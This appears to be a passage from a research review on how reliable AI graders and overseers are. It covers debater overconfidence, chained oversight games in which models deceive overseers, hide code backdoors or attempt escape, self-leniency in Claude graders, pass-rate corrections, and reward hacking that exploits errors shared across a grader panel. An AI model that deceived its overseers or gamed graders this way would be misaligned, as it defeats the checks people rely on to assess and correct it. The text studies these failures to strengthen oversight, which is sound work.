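Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a 75% chance of winning, which is true if both estimates rest on the same information. But each debater had seen its own latest speech and not its opponent's, so two well-calibrated debaters could sometimes both be confident, though not often. When both sides state 75%, one is wrong. For 75% of such statements to be right, for every debate in which both sides were confident there must be at least two in which only the eventual winner was. Well-calibrated debaters could therefore both be this confident in at most a third of debates, but both were in almost two thirds.

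In debates between copies of the same model, each debater knew that its opponent was equally capable, yet its confidence still rose as it heard more counterarguments. This rules out the explanation that the models were underrating opponents that looked weaker. By contrast, the models in the latitude experiments gave too much weight to contrary advice. One possible reason for the difference is that debaters have to defend a side, so their stated confidence may partly express commitment to the role.

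The motions had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether a model defending a false claim is less confident than one defending a true claim. A judge would need that difference to infer from the debaters' confidence which side is right. If both sides usually state about 80%, subtracting 30 points corrects the average but does not help the judge choose between them.

### Chains of overseers

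In layered oversight, a model that people trust oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

They had models play games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and used the results to give each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess:

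overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer succeeds 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game rises linearly with its general capability, between a level too low to play at all and a level above which more capability doesn't help. They measured general capability using Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

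Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for its steps. More steps mean smaller gaps between overseer and opponent, but also more opportunities to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the strongest model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If ratings in the game rise point for point with capability, the formula gives:

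| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. With the ratings from the actual games and the best number of steps for each, Engels and colleagues estimate the success rate at a 400-point gap in general capability as follows:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
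|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates fall further at larger gaps. All of them come from simplified games with models told to deceive, so they are better evidence about how the chances combine than about the risk from any real system.

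The rating formula accounts for how strong the two models are but not for how similar they are. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models accept more errors from solvers in their own family. In a chain built by one company, each overseer would probably come from the same family as the model it oversees, so it might succeed less often than the ratings predict.

The estimates also assume that each new overseer is like any other model of the same capability, although the previous step would have produced it. Grading experiments by Yue and Vance suggest how this could go wrong. One of their graders rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama model trained with that grader refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, a much wider gap. If such a model became the next grader, it might pass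 on a stronger version of the original error, although no one has tested this over several steps.

Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps fail independently. Shared errors can make the real chance higher or lower than the product. If the two steps in the example above always failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 58%. But an error that a grader shares with the model it is checking lowers the chance of success at that step, and an error carried over from one step can lower the chance at the next.

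Overconfidence makes it hard to know how likely a chain of graders is to succeed. Engels and colleagues could count wins because their games had known outcomes. In real use, a developer might have to rely on the graders' own confidence. If every grader in a four-step chain is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, the developer would expect the chain to succeed 81% of the time, but it would succeed only 41% of the time.

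### Developers' tests of their own graders

Developers already use something like a single step of such a chain. When Anthropic assesses a new Claude model, it uses Claude models to score transcripts of simulated conversations. These graders might score a model from their own family too leniently, and Anthropic has tested for this.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no leniency towards transcripts credited to Claude, but some other Claude models were lenient. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored these transcripts more leniently, especially if the prompt reminded them that they were Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less lenient than those two, but still noticeably lenient in three of the four versions of the test.

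Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier version of the model showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *The Quiet Bundling*, an outside test of coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, also reports that neither agent rated its own company's code more favourably.

Anthropic used transcripts from a weaker model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognise its own work. The test therefore isolates the effect of the label, but it can't detect the larger effect that Khullar and colleagues found for text a grader wrote itself, or errors that a grader shares with the model it assesses. For comparisons between companies, Anthropic averages the scores of three graders from different providers, which should reduce the effect of any one grader's favouritism but not of an error that all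 three share.

### Correcting a pass rate with labelled answers

If people label a sample of answers, a developer can estimate how often a grader makes each kind of mistake and correct for it. The method needs two rates:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts.
- *Specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, or 1 minus the false positive rate.

The grader accepts some correct answers and some incorrect ones, so:

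pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the labelled sample.

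Suppose a grader passes 70% of its own answers and 70% of another model's. It passes 95% of the correct answers in both sets, but rejects a larger share of the other model's errors than of its own.

| Answers graded | Pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69 |
| The grader's own | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62 |

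The two models appear tied but actually differ by seven percentage points. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers from each model, and unlimited graded answers, the margin of error is about 5 points for the other model and 7 for the grader's own answers. The margin for the difference is about 8 points, so even these 400 labels would not be quite enough to confirm it. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer, correct or incorrect, contributes most to the uncertainty.

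The correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But these often differ depending on which model wrote the answers. In the mathematics tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the grader accepts 95% of its correct solutions, the pass rate is 94%. Correcting this with the specificity measured on the weak model gives 98%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected rate.

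Training against a grader causes an even larger error. Before training, the grader in Zhou's self-training experiment accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. A developer who used those rates to correct the 94% pass rate after training would estimate an accuracy of 92%, when the true accuracy was 20%. Fresh labels collected after training would reveal the problem but not give a precise estimate. By then, the grader accepted correct answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the correction divides by 0.06 and multiplies any error in the pass rate by about 17.

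#### Whether corrected probabilities carry over

The formula corrects an average but cannot identify which answers are wrong. A rule such as "accept anything above 0.8" needs a correction for each probability. In Afrin and Shihab's September 2026 test of 1,176 transfers, a few labels from the new subject area worked better than a correction carried over from another subject area. The type of correction also mattered. The table gives the main results for eight small judges, and its last column shows how often a correction made the Brier score worse.

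| Correction | Labels from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling by one factor | Another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Rescaling by one factor | The new area (16 labels) | −0.171 | 9% |
| Rescaling and shifting | Another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Rescaling and shifting | The new area (16 labels) | −0.136 | 12% |

In the new area, the simple correction worked almost as well as one fitted there, probably because these judges were badly overconfident nearly everywhere and moving their confidence towards 0.5 at all helped. The correction with an extra parameter overfitted to the old area.

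The two-parameter correction from another area could do more harm to better judges. It made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores worse on average. Sixteen local labels improved Claude's scores without making any transfer worse. Afrin and Shihab treat the Claude result as descriptive because it comes from a single judge.

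A better Brier score did not guarantee better decisions. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, a two-parameter correction from other areas cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.51 to 0.73. A developer who recalibrates a grader may therefore also have to choose a new threshold. None of the judges graded its own answers, so the test does not show whether a correction fitted on other models' answers would work on a grader's own.

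### What graders' scores cannot reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) proved that errors shared by all the graders on a panel cannot be found from the panel's scores alone, unless one makes further assumptions. Finding errors from scores alone would avoid the expense of labels.

Apart from any constant offset, a grader's score is the answer's true quality plus that grader's error. If the true quality were higher by some amount and every grader's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. For example, three graders might each give an answer 8 out of 10 because it deserves an 8, or because it deserves a 5 and all of them overrate it by 3. No calculation on the scores can tell these cases apart, and disagreement between graders reveals only the errors they don't share.

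Gorbett and colleagues' check on pairs of opposite claims does not contradict this. It uses the extra information that exactly one claim in each pair is true, and it found only some of the shared errors.

Shared errors become more harmful when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, since this favours answers that the panel overrates. If the panel's average error has variance v and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected overrating of the best of K answers is at most:

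√(2v × ln K)

Going from 4 answers to 64 raises this limit by a factor of 1.7. Adding graders lowers v only to the extent that their errors are independent.

A developer therefore needs some outside measure of quality, such as human labels or a program's tests. If a stronger model is used instead, its mistakes distort the audit. When it underrates an answer, every grader on the panel will seem to have overrated it, so the stronger model's error will look like one the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference measures can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. They suggest combining measures of different kinds, such as an exact check and a model from outside the panel, rather than two related language models.
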